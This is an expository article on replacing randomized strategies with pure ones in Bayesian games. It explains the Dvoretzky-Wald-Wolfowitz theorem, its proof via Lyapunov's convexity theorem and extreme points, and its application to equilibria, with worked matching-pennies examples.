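# Replacing randomized strategies by pure ones in Bayesian games: the Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem and its limits

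## What does it mean to replace a randomized strategy by a pure one?

A Bayesian game models strategic choice among players who each have private information, called the player's type. In an auction, for example, a bidder knows how much the object is worth to her but can only guess what it is worth to her rivals. Each player observes her type and then acts, and she may choose her action at random, for instance by tossing a coin. Purifying such a randomized strategy means replacing it with a deterministic, or pure, strategy, which assigns a single action to each type, without changing any player's expected payoff. Most of the subject grew out of a theorem about finitely many actions that Aryeh Dvoretzky, Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1951.

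The replacement can work because the types are random. Suppose a player picks heads whenever her type falls in a set of probability one half, and tails otherwise. Her type determines her choice, but an opponent who cannot see her type faces the same odds as if she had tossed a fair coin.

### The model

The idea of a type comes from the economist John Harsanyi. A player who does not know a rival's payoffs has to form a belief about them, then a belief about what the rival believes, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, avoided this regress by modeling the game as if it began with a lottery. Nature draws all the unknown features of the game at once from a "basic probability distribution" that every player knows, now called the common prior. Each player learns only her own part of the result, which is her type. In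 Harsanyi's illustration, two firms compete on price, and each knows its own costs and finances but not the other's.

Our running example is matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the choices match, and player 2 wins 1 from player 1 if they differ. Before choosing, each player privately observes a number between 0 and 1. The common prior is the uniform distribution on the unit square, so the two numbers are independent. They don't affect the payoffs. If player 1 chooses heads with overall probability $p$ and player 2 with overall probability $q$, player 1's expected payoff is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$ and player 2's is the negative of that. Player 1 wants a high $p$ when $q>1/2$ and a low $p$ when $q<1/2$, while player 2 wants a low $q$ when $p>1/2$ and a high $q$ when $p<1/2$, so every equilibrium has $p=q=1/2$.

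In general there are players $1,\dots,n$. Player $i$ has a set of types $T_i$, with a sigma-algebra on it (the collection of events that the player can distinguish), and a set of actions $A_i$. The common prior is a probability measure $\lambda$ on type profiles $t=(t_1,\dots,t_n)$. The payoff $u_i(a,t)$ may depend on everyone's actions and on everyone's types. A pure strategy is a measurable function $f_i$ from $T_i$ to $A_i$, where "measurable" guarantees that the types at which the player takes a given action form an event, and so have a probability. A behavioral strategy $g_i$ is a measurable rule that assigns to each type $t_i$ a probability distribution $g_i(t_i)$ over actions. Pure strategies are the special case in which each of these distributions puts all its weight on one action. When the players use the profile $g=(g_1,\dots,g_n)$, player $i$'s expected payoff is

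$$U_i(g)=\int_T\int_A u_i(a,t)\,g_1(t_1;da_1)\cdots g_n(t_n;da_n)\,\lambda(dt).$$

The inner integral averages over the players' actions at fixed types, with each player randomizing independently. The outer integral averages over types. A profile $g$ is an equilibrium if no player can raise her expected payoff by switching strategies while the others keep theirs, that is, if $U_i(g_i',g_{-i})\le U_i(g)$ for every player $i$ and every strategy $g_i'$, where $g_{-i}$ denotes the other players' strategies. *Characterization of equilibrium existence and purification in general Bayesian games* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2021) sets the model up in this form and also requires that an integrable function of the types bound each payoff, so that the integrals are well defined.

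The terminology in this literature is inconsistent. Khan, Rath and Sun (2006), in *The Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem and purification in atomless finite-action games*, write "mixed strategy" for a behavioral strategy. So do Hosoya and Yu (2021), in *On the Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies in Games*, who concede that the name may look odd and list alternatives, including "transition probability". In most of game theory, a mixed strategy is a lottery over pure strategies that the player holds before she sees her type. Milgrom and Weber (1985), in *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information*, added the distributional strategy, a joint distribution of a player's type and action in which types are distributed according to the prior. Every behavioral strategy generates a distributional strategy, and every distributional strategy comes from a behavioral strategy,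 so the choice between the two is largely a matter of convenience.

### Why anyone wants the randomness gone

One empirical objection to randomized strategies, which He and colleagues repeat from the 1980s literature, is that one rarely sees people make decisions with a randomizing device. Hosoya and Yu add a normative objection. If a solution of a game is something a mediator might propose to the parties in a conflict, a proposal that each party roll dice in private is hard to make and unlikely to be accepted. This second argument seems weaker, since people do settle disputes by drawing lots, though they usually do it openly and together.

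The other, sharper complaint comes from decision theory. If the other players' strategies are fixed, player $i$'s expected payoff from randomizing at any type $t_i$ is a weighted average of her expected payoffs from the single actions, so some single action does at least as well. Greinecker and Podczeck (2013), in *Purification and Independence*, note that a player who maximizes expected utility has no incentive to randomize, because any optimal mixture is a mixture of choices that are optimal on their own.

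Letting every player pick any one of her optimal actions can destroy the equilibrium, because each player's choice affects the others' incentives. In matching pennies, player 1 gains nothing from tossing a coin when player 2 is tossing one too. Her toss only keeps player 2 from gaining by switching. If player 1 always chose heads, player 2 would respond with tails, and they would no longer be in equilibrium. A pure substitute must therefore give the opponents the same odds that the randomization gave them.

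Starting from randomized strategies also makes it easier to prove that an equilibrium exists, because standard existence proofs need a convex set of strategies. Randomized strategies form such a set, since an average of probability distributions is again a probability distribution, but a pure choice between heads and tails has no option halfway between the two. Greinecker and Podczeck describe purification theorems as tools for a two-step argument that first proves that an equilibrium in randomized strategies exists, which is possible in great generality, and then constructs a pure equilibrium from it.

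### Why the types have to be dispersed

Without the private numbers, each player in matching pennies has only one possible type, so a pure strategy is a single action. In each of the four pure profiles, the loser wants to switch. The game has an equilibrium in which both players choose heads with probability one half, but neither player's strategy in it can be replaced by a pure one.

A few types are not enough either. With three equally likely types per player, drawn independently, a pure strategy can produce heads with probability 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, but not 1/2. Four equally likely types would allow 1/2, but not 1/3, which the equilibrium of another game may require. A pure strategy can produce every probability if the type distribution is atomless, which means that every event of positive probability splits into two events of positive probability. No single type then has positive probability.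 The uniform distribution on $[0,1]$ is atomless, and a player whose type follows it can produce heads with any probability $p$ by choosing heads when $t_i<p$.

Greinecker and Podczeck note that a probability space is atomless exactly when it contains an infinite sequence of independent events, each of probability one half. On $[0,1]$, the events that the first binary digit of $t_i$ is 0, that the second is 0, and so on form such a sequence. A player who observes $t_i$ has in effect observed infinitely many fair coin tosses. In the penny game, "heads if $t_i<1/2$" is the rule "heads if the first digit is 0", and the players are in equilibrium when both follow it. Radner and Rosenthal proved a general result of this kind in *Private Information and Pure-Strategy Equilibria* (1982), for games with finitely many players and moves in which each player's private observation is atomless and independent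 of the other players' observations and payoffs.

Purification has another meaning in game theory, which comes from a 1973 paper by Harsanyi. He started from a game of complete information, in which everybody knows all the payoffs, and added a small private shock to each player's payoffs. In matching pennies without types, let player $i$ receive an extra $\varepsilon\eta_i$ for choosing heads, where $\eta_i$ is uniform on $[-1,1]$, independent of the other player's shock, and known only to $i$. Choosing heads exactly when $\eta_i>0$ is then an equilibrium for every $\varepsilon>0$. Because the opponent plays heads half of the time, only the shock makes one action better than the other, and almost every type strictly prefers the action it chooses. Harsanyi proved that, for almost all finite games of complete information, every equilibrium is a limit of such pure equilibria as the shocks shrink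 to zero. The theorems that descend from the 1951 result do not change the payoffs. In them the types are part of the original game, the aim is an exact substitute in that game, and players remain indifferent. In the penny game with private numbers, a player who follows "heads if $t_i<1/2$" would earn just as much from the opposite choice at every type.

### What counts as an equivalent strategy

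In the penny game, the types are pure noise, so only the frequency of each side matters. When payoffs depend on types, a deterministic rule can match a randomized strategy's frequencies but not its payoffs, or vice versa. Khan and colleagues therefore distinguish several notions of equivalence that earlier papers had left partly implicit.

Let $g$ be a profile of behavioral strategies and $g^*$ a profile meant to replace it. The two are payoff equivalent if $U_i(g)=U_i(g^*)$ for every player $i$. They are strongly payoff equivalent if, in addition,

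$$U_i(g_i',g_{-i})=U_i(g_i',g^*_{-i})$$

for every player $i$ and every strategy $g_i'$ that this player might adopt instead. In words, whatever one player does, she earns the same against the original strategies of the others as against their replacements.

Distribution equivalence, which concerns actions rather than payoffs, requires each player's strategy and its replacement to produce the same overall distribution of actions. Khan and colleagues' model includes a common state, a variable with finitely many values that can affect everyone's payoffs and the distribution of types. They require the two distributions of actions to agree given each value of the state. An example with two equally likely states, rain and sun, shows why. Let a player's type be uniform on $[0,1/2]$ in the rain and on $[1/2,1]$ in the sun. If she replaces a fair coin toss at every type by "heads if $t_i<1/2$", heads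 still comes up half the time overall, but always in the rain and never in the sun, which matters to an opponent whose payoff depends on the weather. The rule "heads if $t_i$ lies in $[0,1/4)$ or in $[1/2,3/4)$" gives heads half the time in each state.

A further requirement, the support condition, is that for almost every type the pure strategy picks an action to which the original strategy gave positive probability at that type. A pure profile $g^*$ is a strong purification of $g$ if it is strongly payoff equivalent and distribution equivalent to $g$ and meets the support condition. According to Khan and colleagues, strong purification is stronger than all earlier concepts of purification.

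Two of their examples show that payoffs and distributions are separate matters. Both have a single player, whose type is uniform on $[0,1]$ and whose actions are 0 and 1. Because there are no opponents whose strategies could change, payoff equivalence and strong payoff equivalence coincide.

In the first example the player's original strategy $g$ chooses each action with probability one half at every type. The candidate replacement is

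$$g^*(t)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } 0\le t<1/2,\\ 0 & \text{if } 1/2\le t\le 1.\end{cases}$$

Both strategies produce each action half of the time. The support condition holds because $g$ gives positive probability to both actions at every type. Let action 1 always give a payoff of 0, and let action 0 give 1 when $t<1/2$ and 0 otherwise. Under $g$, the player's type is below 1/2 with probability 1/2, and she then picks action 0 with probability 1/2, so her expected payoff is 1/4. Under $g^*$, her expected payoff is 0, because she takes action 0 only at types where its payoff is 0.

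A different pure strategy avoids the problem with $g^*$. If the player chooses action 0 on $[0,1/4)$ and on $[1/2,3/4)$, and action 1 elsewhere, she takes each action half of the time and earns 1/4, as before. It also matters that $g$ was not optimal, since a player who chose action 0 at every type below one half would earn 1/2. If $g$ had mixed only among actions optimal at each type, any replacement that met the support condition would have earned the same payoff. For arbitrary strategies, matching the frequencies and meeting the support condition do not guarantee this, so Khan and colleagues conclude that a reasonable notion of purification for a general profile has to require equal expected payoffs explicitly.

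In the second example, the payoff is 1 whatever the player does, so any two strategies are payoff equivalent. The original strategy tosses a fair coin between the two actions when $t<1/2$ and chooses action 1 when $t\ge 1/2$, so the overall probability of action 1 is 3/4. The pure strategy "always 0" never produces action 1, so it is payoff equivalent but not distribution equivalent. A second pure strategy, which chooses action 1 when $t<3/4$ and action 0 when $t\ge 3/4$, is both payoff and distribution equivalent. But it violates the support condition, because it chooses action 0 at types where the original strategy always chooses action 1. Choosing action 0 on $[0,1/4)$ and action 1 elsewhere satisfies the support condition too, and so gives a strong purification.

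Hosoya and Yu define equivalence for individual strategies. A strategy $f_i'$ is exactly equivalent to $f_i$ if replacing $f_i$ with $f_i'$ leaves every player's expected payoff unchanged, whatever strategies the other players use. If every player has such a substitute, the strategies can be replaced one by one without changing any payoff, so the resulting profile is strongly payoff equivalent to the original. Exact equivalence is a stronger condition than strong payoff equivalence because it must hold against all strategies of the other players, not only those in the given profile.

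### From one equilibrium to another

The strong form of payoff equivalence earns its place because it carries equilibria over. Suppose $g$ is an equilibrium and $g^*$ is strongly payoff equivalent to it. Let player $i$ consider abandoning $g_i^*$ for some other strategy $g_i'$. Then

$$U_i(g_i',g^*_{-i})=U_i(g_i',g_{-i})\le U_i(g)=U_i(g^*).$$

The first equality follows from the clause about deviations, the inequality holds because $g$ is an equilibrium, and the last step follows from the payoff equivalence of $g$ and $g^*$. So the deviation does not raise the player's payoff, and $g^*$ is also an equilibrium.

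Payoff equivalence alone does not guarantee that the pure profile is an equilibrium. In matching pennies with private numbers, both players toss fair coins in the original equilibrium and have an expected payoff of 0. Suppose player 1 chooses heads at every type and player 2 chooses heads only when $t_2<1/2$. Both players still expect 0, so this pure profile is payoff equivalent to the original. But player 2 can now win 1 for certain by switching to tails at every type, whereas the same switch would have earned an expected payoff of 0 against player 1's coin. If player 1 instead chooses heads only when $t_1<1/2$, every strategy of player 2 has an expected payoff of 0, as it did against the coin, and the pure profile is an equilibrium.

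## What does the Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem say, and why is it true?

In the penny and weather examples, a pure strategy had to reproduce only one or two probabilities, and a suitable rule was easy to find by hand. The Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem guarantees that such a rule exists for any finite list of such requirements, as long as the types are atomless and there are finitely many actions. The theorem applies to one player's strategy at a time, so the notation below omits the player index.

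### The statement

Let $T$ be the set of types and let $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_m$ be finite atomless measures on it. (A finite measure is like a probability measure, except that its total need not be 1.) Let $f_1,\dots,f_n$ be nonnegative measurable functions on $T$ with $f_1(t)+\dots+f_n(t)=1$ for every type $t$. Then there are measurable functions $f_1^*,\dots,f_n^*$ that take only the values 0 and 1, also sum to 1 at every type, and satisfy

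$$\int_T f_j^*\,d\mu_k=\int_T f_j\,d\mu_k\qquad\text{for all } j=1,\dots,n \text{ and } k=1,\dots,m.$$

Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz proved this in *Relations among certain ranges of vector measures* (1951). To apply it to strategies, let $f_j(t)$ be the probability that a behavioral strategy takes action $j$ at type $t$. Exactly one of the functions $f_j^*$ equals 1 at each type, so together they describe a pure strategy. This strategy divides $T$ into disjoint events $S_1,\dots,S_n$. The player takes action $j$ on $S_j$, and $\mu_k(S_j)$ equals the integral of $f_j$ with respect to $\mu_k$.

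With only one measure on the unit interval, the proof is easy, because we can cut the interval from left to right into pieces of the required sizes. Several measures make it harder because the same pieces must have the right sizes under all of them. In the weather example, the two measures are the distributions of the player's type in the rain and in the sun.

For a less trivial case, let types lie in $[0,1]$ and let a player with two actions choose action 1 with probability $t$ when her type is $t$. Let $\mu_1$ be the uniform measure and $\mu_2$ the measure with density $2t$, which puts more weight on high types. The integrals to reproduce are

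$$\int_0^1 t\,dt=\frac12\qquad\text{and}\qquad\int_0^1 t\cdot 2t\,dt=\frac23 .$$

Choosing action 1 exactly when $t$ is in $[5/12,11/12]$ reproduces both integrals. An interval $[a,a+\tfrac12]$ always has probability 1/2 under $\mu_1$, and its probability under $\mu_2$ is $(a+\tfrac12)^2-a^2=a+\tfrac14$, which equals 2/3 when $a=5/12$. The integrals for action 2 also match, because the two actions' integrals add up to the total of each measure. Choosing action 1 on $[0,1/12]$ and $[7/12,1]$ works too. The more obvious rule, action 1 when $t>1/2$, fails because it gives action 1 the right probability under $\mu_1$ but a probability of 3/4 under $\mu_2$.

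The single interval in the example is an instance of a general construction for two atomless measures with the same null events. Dai and Feinberg (2010), in *On maximal ranges of vector measures for subsets and purification*, sort the types by the ratio of the two densities and slide a band of fixed $\mu_1$-measure from the bottom to the top. The band's $\mu_2$-measure changes continuously from the lowest possible value to the highest, so at some position it equals the required one. In the example the ratio is $2t$, so the bands are intervals.

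Dvoretzky and his coauthors note in a remark that the pure strategy can also meet the support condition. This follows from sorting the types into finitely many events according to which actions the randomized strategy plays with positive probability, then applying the theorem on each event with only those actions. Milgrom and Weber later credited this property to a companion article that the three had published in the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics*. Khan and colleagues point out that the companion article does not prove it, and they give their own proof.

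### Statistical decisions

The theorem came out of statistics. In the problem that Dvoretzky and colleagues had in mind, a statistician observes a random quantity $x$ and must take one of $n$ decisions. The distribution of $x$ is one of $F_1,\dots,F_m$, but the statistician does not know which. If $F_k$ is the true one, decision $j$ at observation $x$ causes a loss $W_{kj}(x)\ge 0$. A randomized decision rule takes decision $j$ with probability $f_j(x)$, and its risk, or expected loss, under $F_k$ is

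$$r_k(f)=\sum_{j=1}^n\int W_{kj}(x)\,f_j(x)\,dF_k(x).$$

If the distributions are atomless, there is a nonrandomized rule $f^*$ with $r_k(f^*)=r_k(f)$ for every $k$. To see why, let $\nu_{kj}(S)$ be the integral of $W_{kj}$ over the event $S$ with respect to $F_k$. Each $\nu_{kj}$ is an atomless measure, so the theorem gives a nonrandomized rule $f^*$ with the same integrals as $f$ with respect to all $mn$ measures. Summing over $j$ shows that the risks are equal. An integral of losses may be infinite, but the 1951 paper extends the theorem to measures that take infinite values. The same method works for players in a game, with payoffs in place of losses. Payoffs can be negative, but the theorem also covers measures with negative values.

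The theorem involves several measures because a statistician who does not know the true distribution needs a deterministic rule that performs as well as the randomized one under every candidate distribution, not just under one or on average. The example above is a small instance. Suppose $x$ is either uniform on $[0,1]$ or has density $2x$, and a test declares for the rising density with probability $x$. It does so wrongly half of the time when the distribution is uniform, and correctly two thirds of the time when the density is rising. The deterministic test that declares for the rising density on $[5/12,11/12]$ has the same two rates. The theorem reproduces the performance of a randomized rule even when that performance is poor, as it is here. Declaring for the rising density whenever $x>1/2$ has the same error rate under the uniform distribution but is right three quarters of the time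 when the density is rising.

*Elimination of randomization in statistical decision theory reconsidered* (1985) states the result in the language of decision theory. The nonrandomized rules are essentially complete, which means that for any rule, some nonrandomized rule does at least as well under every distribution.

In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald had already applied results on zero-sum two-person games to statistical decisions. He proved, under weak conditions, that minimax rules exist, meaning rules whose largest risk over the possible distributions is as small as possible. A minimax rule may be randomized, but a nonrandomized substitute has the same risk under each distribution, so it is minimax too. Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz restated their result for a game in which player 1 picks the distribution and player 2, who sees $x$, picks the decision rule. For every randomized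 strategy of player 2 there is a pure one with the same expected outcome against every strategy of player 1. Nothing similar holds for player 1, who has finitely many strategies, observes nothing, and may still have to randomize. In a Bayesian game, however, the method can apply to every player in turn.

### Lyapunov's theorem and the case of two actions

The original proof uses a theorem that Aleksei Lyapunov published in 1940. The vector $\mu(S)=(\mu_1(S),\dots,\mu_m(S))$ lists the measures of an event $S$, and the range of $\mu$ is the set of these vectors for all events. Lyapunov proved that the range is compact and, if the measures are atomless, convex. According to Uhl's *The range of a vector-valued measure* (1969), Paul Halmos simplified the proofs in 1948.

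We can compute the range explicitly for the two measures of the running example. Among the events with $\mu_1$-measure $x$, the interval $[0,x]$ has the smallest $\mu_2$-measure, $x^2$, and $[1-x,1]$ has the largest, $2x-x^2$. Sliding an interval of length $x$ from left to right gives every $\mu_2$-measure in between. So the range is the lens-shaped region between the curves $y=x^2$ and $y=2x-x^2$, which is convex and contains the point $(1/2,2/3)$.

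The case of two actions follows quickly. Let $f(t)$ be the probability of action 1 at type $t$. For a number $s$ between 0 and 1, let $E_s$ be the event that $f(t)>s$. A type $t$ belongs to $E_s$ for exactly a fraction $f(t)$ of the thresholds $s$, so

$$\int_T f\,d\mu=\int_0^1\mu(E_s)\,ds .$$

The right-hand side is an average of points in the range. Because the range is convex and closed, it contains this average, so some event $S$ satisfies $\mu(S)=\int f\,d\mu$. The player takes action 1 on $S$ and action 2 elsewhere. She could also carry out the original strategy $f$ by drawing a threshold $s$ at random before she sees her type and then following the pure rule "action 1 if $f(t)>s$". By Lyapunov's theorem, a single pure rule achieves the average of what these threshold rules achieve.

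With three or more actions, choosing the events one at a time can fail, because an unlucky choice of $S_1$ can make it impossible to find $S_2$. Suppose, with the same two measures, that the player chooses action 1 with probability 1/2 at every type, and otherwise action 2 if $t\le 1/2$ and action 3 if $t>1/2$. The integrals for action 1 are both 1/2, and the event $[0,1/4)\cup(3/4,1]$ matches them. The event for action 2 must then lie inside $[1/4,3/4]$ and have $\mu_1$-measure 1/4 and $\mu_2$-measure 1/8. But every event in that interval with $\mu_1$-measure 1/4 has $\mu_2$-measure at least 3/16.

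The remedy is to work separately on events where the probabilities are constant. Let $Y$ be such an event, and let $c_1,\dots,c_n$ be the probabilities of the actions on it. The range of $\mu$ on subsets of $Y$ is convex and contains 0 and $\mu(Y)$, so it also contains $c_1\mu(Y)$. Some subset of $Y$ therefore has the share $c_1$ of $Y$ under every measure at once. The player takes action 1 on that subset, and the same step divides the rest of $Y$ among the other actions. In the example, the probabilities are constant on $[0,1/2]$ and on $(1/2,1]$. Action 1 gets half of each interval, for instance $[1/8,3/8]$ and $[5/8,7/8]$, and the remainders go to actions 2 and 3.

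This proof is complete only if every behavioral strategy has the same integrals as some strategy whose probabilities take only finitely many values. Dvoretzky and his coauthors proved this geometrically. They collected the $mn$ integrals of each strategy in a vector and showed that the set of all such vectors is compact and convex. Every point of the set is therefore a weighted average of finitely many extreme points, which are points that do not lie inside any line segment contained in the set. They also showed that every extreme point comes from a pure strategy. Averaging these pure strategies with the same weights gives a strategy whose probabilities take at most $2^{mn-m+1}$ values.

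The theorem applies only to integrals that come from an actual strategy. Dai and Feinberg (2011), in *Extension of Lyapunov's convexity theorem to subranges*, give an example with three atomless measures on $[0,6]$ and the target vectors $(56,29,31)$, $(24,41,19)$ and $(30,60,75)$, which add up to the total of the measures. Each target, and each sum of two targets, is the measure vector of some event, but no partition into three events has these vectors. By the theorem, no behavioral strategy has them as its integrals either.

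### The extreme-point proof

In 1966 Joram Lindenstrauss published a short proof of Lyapunov's theorem that uses extreme points among the strategies themselves. Edwards (1987), in *On a theorem of Dvoretsky, Wald, and Wolfowitz concerning Liapounov measures*, extended the method to any finite number of actions. The extended method proves the whole Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem at once, without relying on Lyapunov's theorem.

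Akemann and Weaver (2013), in *A Lyapunov type theorem from Kadison-Singer*, compare the set of functions with values between 0 and 1 to a cube. With $N$ types and two actions, a strategy is a point of the cube $[0,1]^N$, whose coordinates are the probabilities of action 1 at each type. The pure strategies are the vertices, which are also the extreme points. With infinitely many types, the set of functions replaces the cube, and its extreme points are the functions that take only the values 0 and 1. Lindenstrauss's version of Lyapunov's theorem is that integration against finitely many atomless measures maps the extreme points onto the same set as the whole "cube".

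To prove the theorem, let $\mu$ be the sum of the measures $\mu_k$ (or of their absolute values, if some take negative values). It is also atomless. Fix the behavioral strategy $f=(f_1,\dots,f_n)$, and let $C$ be the set of all behavioral strategies $h=(h_1,\dots,h_n)$ with the same integrals as $f$. We treat strategies that differ only on a $\mu$-null event as the same. We want to find a pure strategy in $C$.

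The set $C$ is not empty, since it contains $f$, and it is convex, because an average of two strategies with the same integrals again has those integrals. It is also compact in the weak-star topology, in which a sequence of functions $h^r$ converges to $h$ if $\int h^r g\,d\mu$ converges to $\int h g\,d\mu$ for every integrable function $g$. The Banach-Alaoglu theorem implies that the set of all behavioral strategies is weak-star compact. Each $\mu_k$ has an integrable density $g_k$ with respect to $\mu$, so the constraint on $\int h_j\,d\mu_k=\int h_j g_k\,d\mu$ still holds in the limit. Hence $C$ is a closed subset of a compact set, and so is compact. Pointwise convergence would not be enough for this argument. Suppose types are uniform, and consider the pure rules "action 1 if the $r$-th binary digit of $t$ is 0" for $r=1,2,3,\dots$. Any two of these rules disagree on half of the types,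 so no subsequence converges pointwise, but the rules converge weak-star to the strategy that tosses a fair coin at every type. Since this limit is not pure, the set of pure strategies is not closed, and the argument can't be run with pure strategies alone.

The set $C$ is nonempty, compact and convex, so by the Krein-Milman theorem it has an extreme point $h$. Suppose $h$ is not pure. Then some action has probability strictly between 0 and 1 on an event of positive measure, and because the probabilities sum to 1, so does another. There are only finitely many pairs of actions, so there are two actions $i$ and $j$, a number $\delta>0$ and an event $Z$ with $\mu(Z)>0$ such that $h_i$ and $h_j$ both lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$ on $Z$.

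Since $\mu$ is atomless, $Z$ splits into $m+1$ disjoint events $Z_0,\dots,Z_m$ of positive measure. Look for numbers $c_0,\dots,c_m$ with

$$c_0\,\mu_k(Z_0)+c_1\,\mu_k(Z_1)+\dots+c_m\,\mu_k(Z_m)=0\qquad\text{for } k=1,\dots,m.$$

These are $m$ linear equations in $m+1$ unknowns, so they have a nonzero solution, which we can scale so that $|c_r| \le \delta$ for every $r$. Let $\zeta$ be the function that equals $c_r$ on $Z_r$ and 0 outside $Z$. Its integral is zero under every $\mu_k$.

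Adding $\zeta$ to $h_i$ and subtracting it from $h_j$ gives a strategy $h^+$, and doing the opposite gives $h^-$. In both, the probabilities still lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, and all the integrals are unchanged, so $h^+$ and $h^-$ belong to $C$. They are different, and $h$ lies halfway between them, which contradicts the choice of $h$ as an extreme point. So $h$ is pure, and it has the same integrals as $f$.

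To perturb the strategy in the running example, split $[1/5,4/5)$ into three intervals of length 1/5, and let $\zeta$ equal $0.1$, $-0.2$ and $0.1$ on them, from left to right. The intervals have equal $\mu_1$-measure, so the changes cancel under $\mu_1$. They also cancel under $\mu_2$, because the intervals have $\mu_2$-measures 3/25, 5/25 and 7/25, and $0.1\cdot 3-0.2\cdot 5+0.1\cdot 7=0$. Choosing action 1 with probability $t+\zeta(t)$ or $t-\zeta(t)$ therefore gives the same integrals, 1/2 and 2/3, as choosing it with probability $t$.

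Much of this was already in the 1951 paper, where the step from extreme points to pure strategies also perturbs a fractional strategy in both directions. But that perturbation can change the vector of integrals, so it only shows that the extreme points of the set of vectors come from pure strategies, and Lyapunov's theorem is needed for the other points. Lindenstrauss's perturbation keeps the integrals fixed, so it works for every point. However, his proof is not constructive, so unlike the sliding interval, it doesn't show where the player should take each action.

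### Where atomlessness and finiteness enter

The proof uses atomlessness only once, to split $Z$ into $m+1$ pieces. If $Z$ were a single type of positive probability, it could not be split, and a perturbation at that type alone would change the integrals. The argument still limits randomization when there are finitely many types. With two actions and $m$ measures, if a strategy randomizes at more than $m$ types, some perturbation leaves all the integrals unchanged, so the strategy is not extreme. An extreme point of $C$ therefore randomizes at no more than $m$ types. For example, with three equally likely types and a target probability of 1/2, an extreme strategy can take action 1 at one type, take action 2 at another, and toss a coin at the third. No pure strategy can replace that coin toss and still meet the target. The range in Lyapunov's theorem remains compact when the measures have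 atoms, but it may have gaps.

The proof uses the finite number of measures at the same point, since the linear system must have fewer equations than unknowns. Suppose the running example has a third measure $\mu_3$, with density $3t^2$. The strategy that takes action 1 with probability $t$ has integral 3/4 under $\mu_3$, but the interval $[5/12,11/12]$ has $\mu_3$-measure of only about 0.70, so it no longer matches the strategy. A union of two intervals does match it. With $s=1/\sqrt{24}\approx 0.204$, the event $[\tfrac12-s,\tfrac12]\cup[\tfrac12+s,1]$ has measures 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. The theorem guarantees that a matching event still exists after adding any finite number of further densities $4t^3$, $5t^4$ and so on.

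No event $S$ can match all of these densities at once, so no pure strategy can satisfy this infinite list of requirements, even though every measure on the list is atomless. Suppose such an $S$ existed. Then the difference between its indicator function, which is 1 on $S$ and 0 elsewhere, and the function $t$ would have integral zero against every power of $t$, hence against every polynomial, and hence against every continuous function. The difference would therefore be zero at almost every type. This is impossible because the indicator function takes only the values 0 and 1, while $t$ lies strictly between them except at the endpoints.

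Uhl recounts that in 1945 Lyapunov himself gave counterexamples to his theorem in infinite-dimensional spaces, where both convexity and compactness can fail. Edwards therefore assumes what the perturbation step requires, which is that on every event of positive measure there is a bounded function, not almost everywhere zero, whose integral with respect to the vector measure is zero. This condition is equivalent to atomlessness in finitely many dimensions but stronger in infinitely many, and under it the Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem still holds for any finite number of actions.

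## How does the theorem turn randomized equilibria into pure ones when actions are finite?

The statistician in the 1951 theorem knows the loss functions in advance, but in a Bayesian game a player's expected payoff from an action depends on what her opponents do at each of their types. If everyone's strategy is to become pure, her opponents' strategies will change along with hers. The integrals that her new strategy has to reproduce therefore seem to change at the same time.

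Two assumptions, private values and conditional independence, remove the difficulty. Private values means that a player's payoff depends on everyone's actions, her own type and possibly a common state with finitely many values, but not on her opponents' types. Conditional independence means that the types are independent given the state. An opponent's strategy then affects a player's problem only through the probability of each action in each state. Replacing it with a pure strategy that keeps these probabilities leaves her problem unchanged, so we can replace the strategies one player at a time.

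### Only the action frequencies matter

Let the states be $k=1,\dots,m$, with probabilities $\pi_k>0$, and let $\mu_{ik}$ be the distribution of player $i$'s type in state $k$, which we take to be atomless. Each player has finitely many actions. If player $j$ uses the behavioral strategy $g_j$, the frequency of her action $a_j$ in state $k$ is

$$\gamma_{jk}(a_j)=\int_{T_j} g_j(t_j;a_j)\,\mu_{jk}(dt_j).$$

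Suppose player $i$ has type $t_i$ and takes action $a_i$. Her expected payoff in state $k$ is

$$v_{ik}(a_i,t_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}u_i(a_i,a_{-i},k,t_i)\prod_{j\ne i}\gamma_{jk}(a_j),$$

where the sum runs over all combinations $a_{-i}$ of the opponents' actions. Conditional independence justifies multiplying the frequencies, because within a state no player's type carries information about anyone else's. Private values are needed because, if $u_i$ also depended on $t_j$, it would matter which of player $j$'s types take an action, and the frequency alone does not determine that. Averaging over player $i$'s own actions, her types and the states gives her total expected payoff:

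$$U_i(g)=\sum_{k=1}^m\pi_k\int_{T_i}\sum_{a_i}v_{ik}(a_i,t_i)\,g_i(t_i;a_i)\,\mu_{ik}(dt_i).$$

Khan and colleagues base their treatment of finite-action games on this reduction. It allows some correlation between players' types, since a player can use her own type to infer something about the state and hence about the other players' types. But all the correlation must come from a state with finitely many values. Some restriction of this kind is necessary even with two actions, as Radner and Rosenthal showed with a version of matching pennies that has dependent types and no pure equilibrium.

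### A penny game with two states

Suppose matching pennies is played in one of two equally likely states, "flat" and "rising". The players' types are independent given the state. Each type is uniform on $[0,1]$ in the flat state and has density $2t$ on $[0,1]$ in the rising state. The payoffs are the usual ones in both states, so the state affects only the distribution of types. A player of type $t$ assigns the rising state probability $2t/(1+2t)$, which increases from 0 at $t=0$ to 2/3 at $t=1$.

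The players are in equilibrium if both toss a fair coin at every type. Replacing player 1's coin with the rule "heads on $[0,1/2]$", which worked when the types were uniform, breaks this equilibrium. The rule produces heads with probability 1/2 in the flat state but only 1/4 in the rising one, so player 2, who wants the coins to differ, gains by playing heads at every type. She then earns 0 on average in the flat state and 1/2 in the rising state, or 1/4 overall.

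A pure strategy can still be exploited even if it plays heads half the time overall. Take "heads on $[0,c]$" with $c=(\sqrt5-1)/2\approx0.618$. The probability of heads is $c$ in the flat state and $c^2\approx0.382$ in the rising state, which averages to exactly one half. But player 2's type gives her some information about the state, and she earns about 0.06 on average if she picks tails at types below 1/2 and heads at types above 1/2.

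"Heads on $[1/4,3/4]$" does work, because its probability of heads is $3/4-1/4=1/2$ in the flat state and $9/16-1/16=1/2$ in the rising state. Whatever player 2 infers from her type, she faces even odds, so neither choice gives her an advantage. If both players follow this rule, they are in a pure equilibrium, and each still has an expected payoff of 0.

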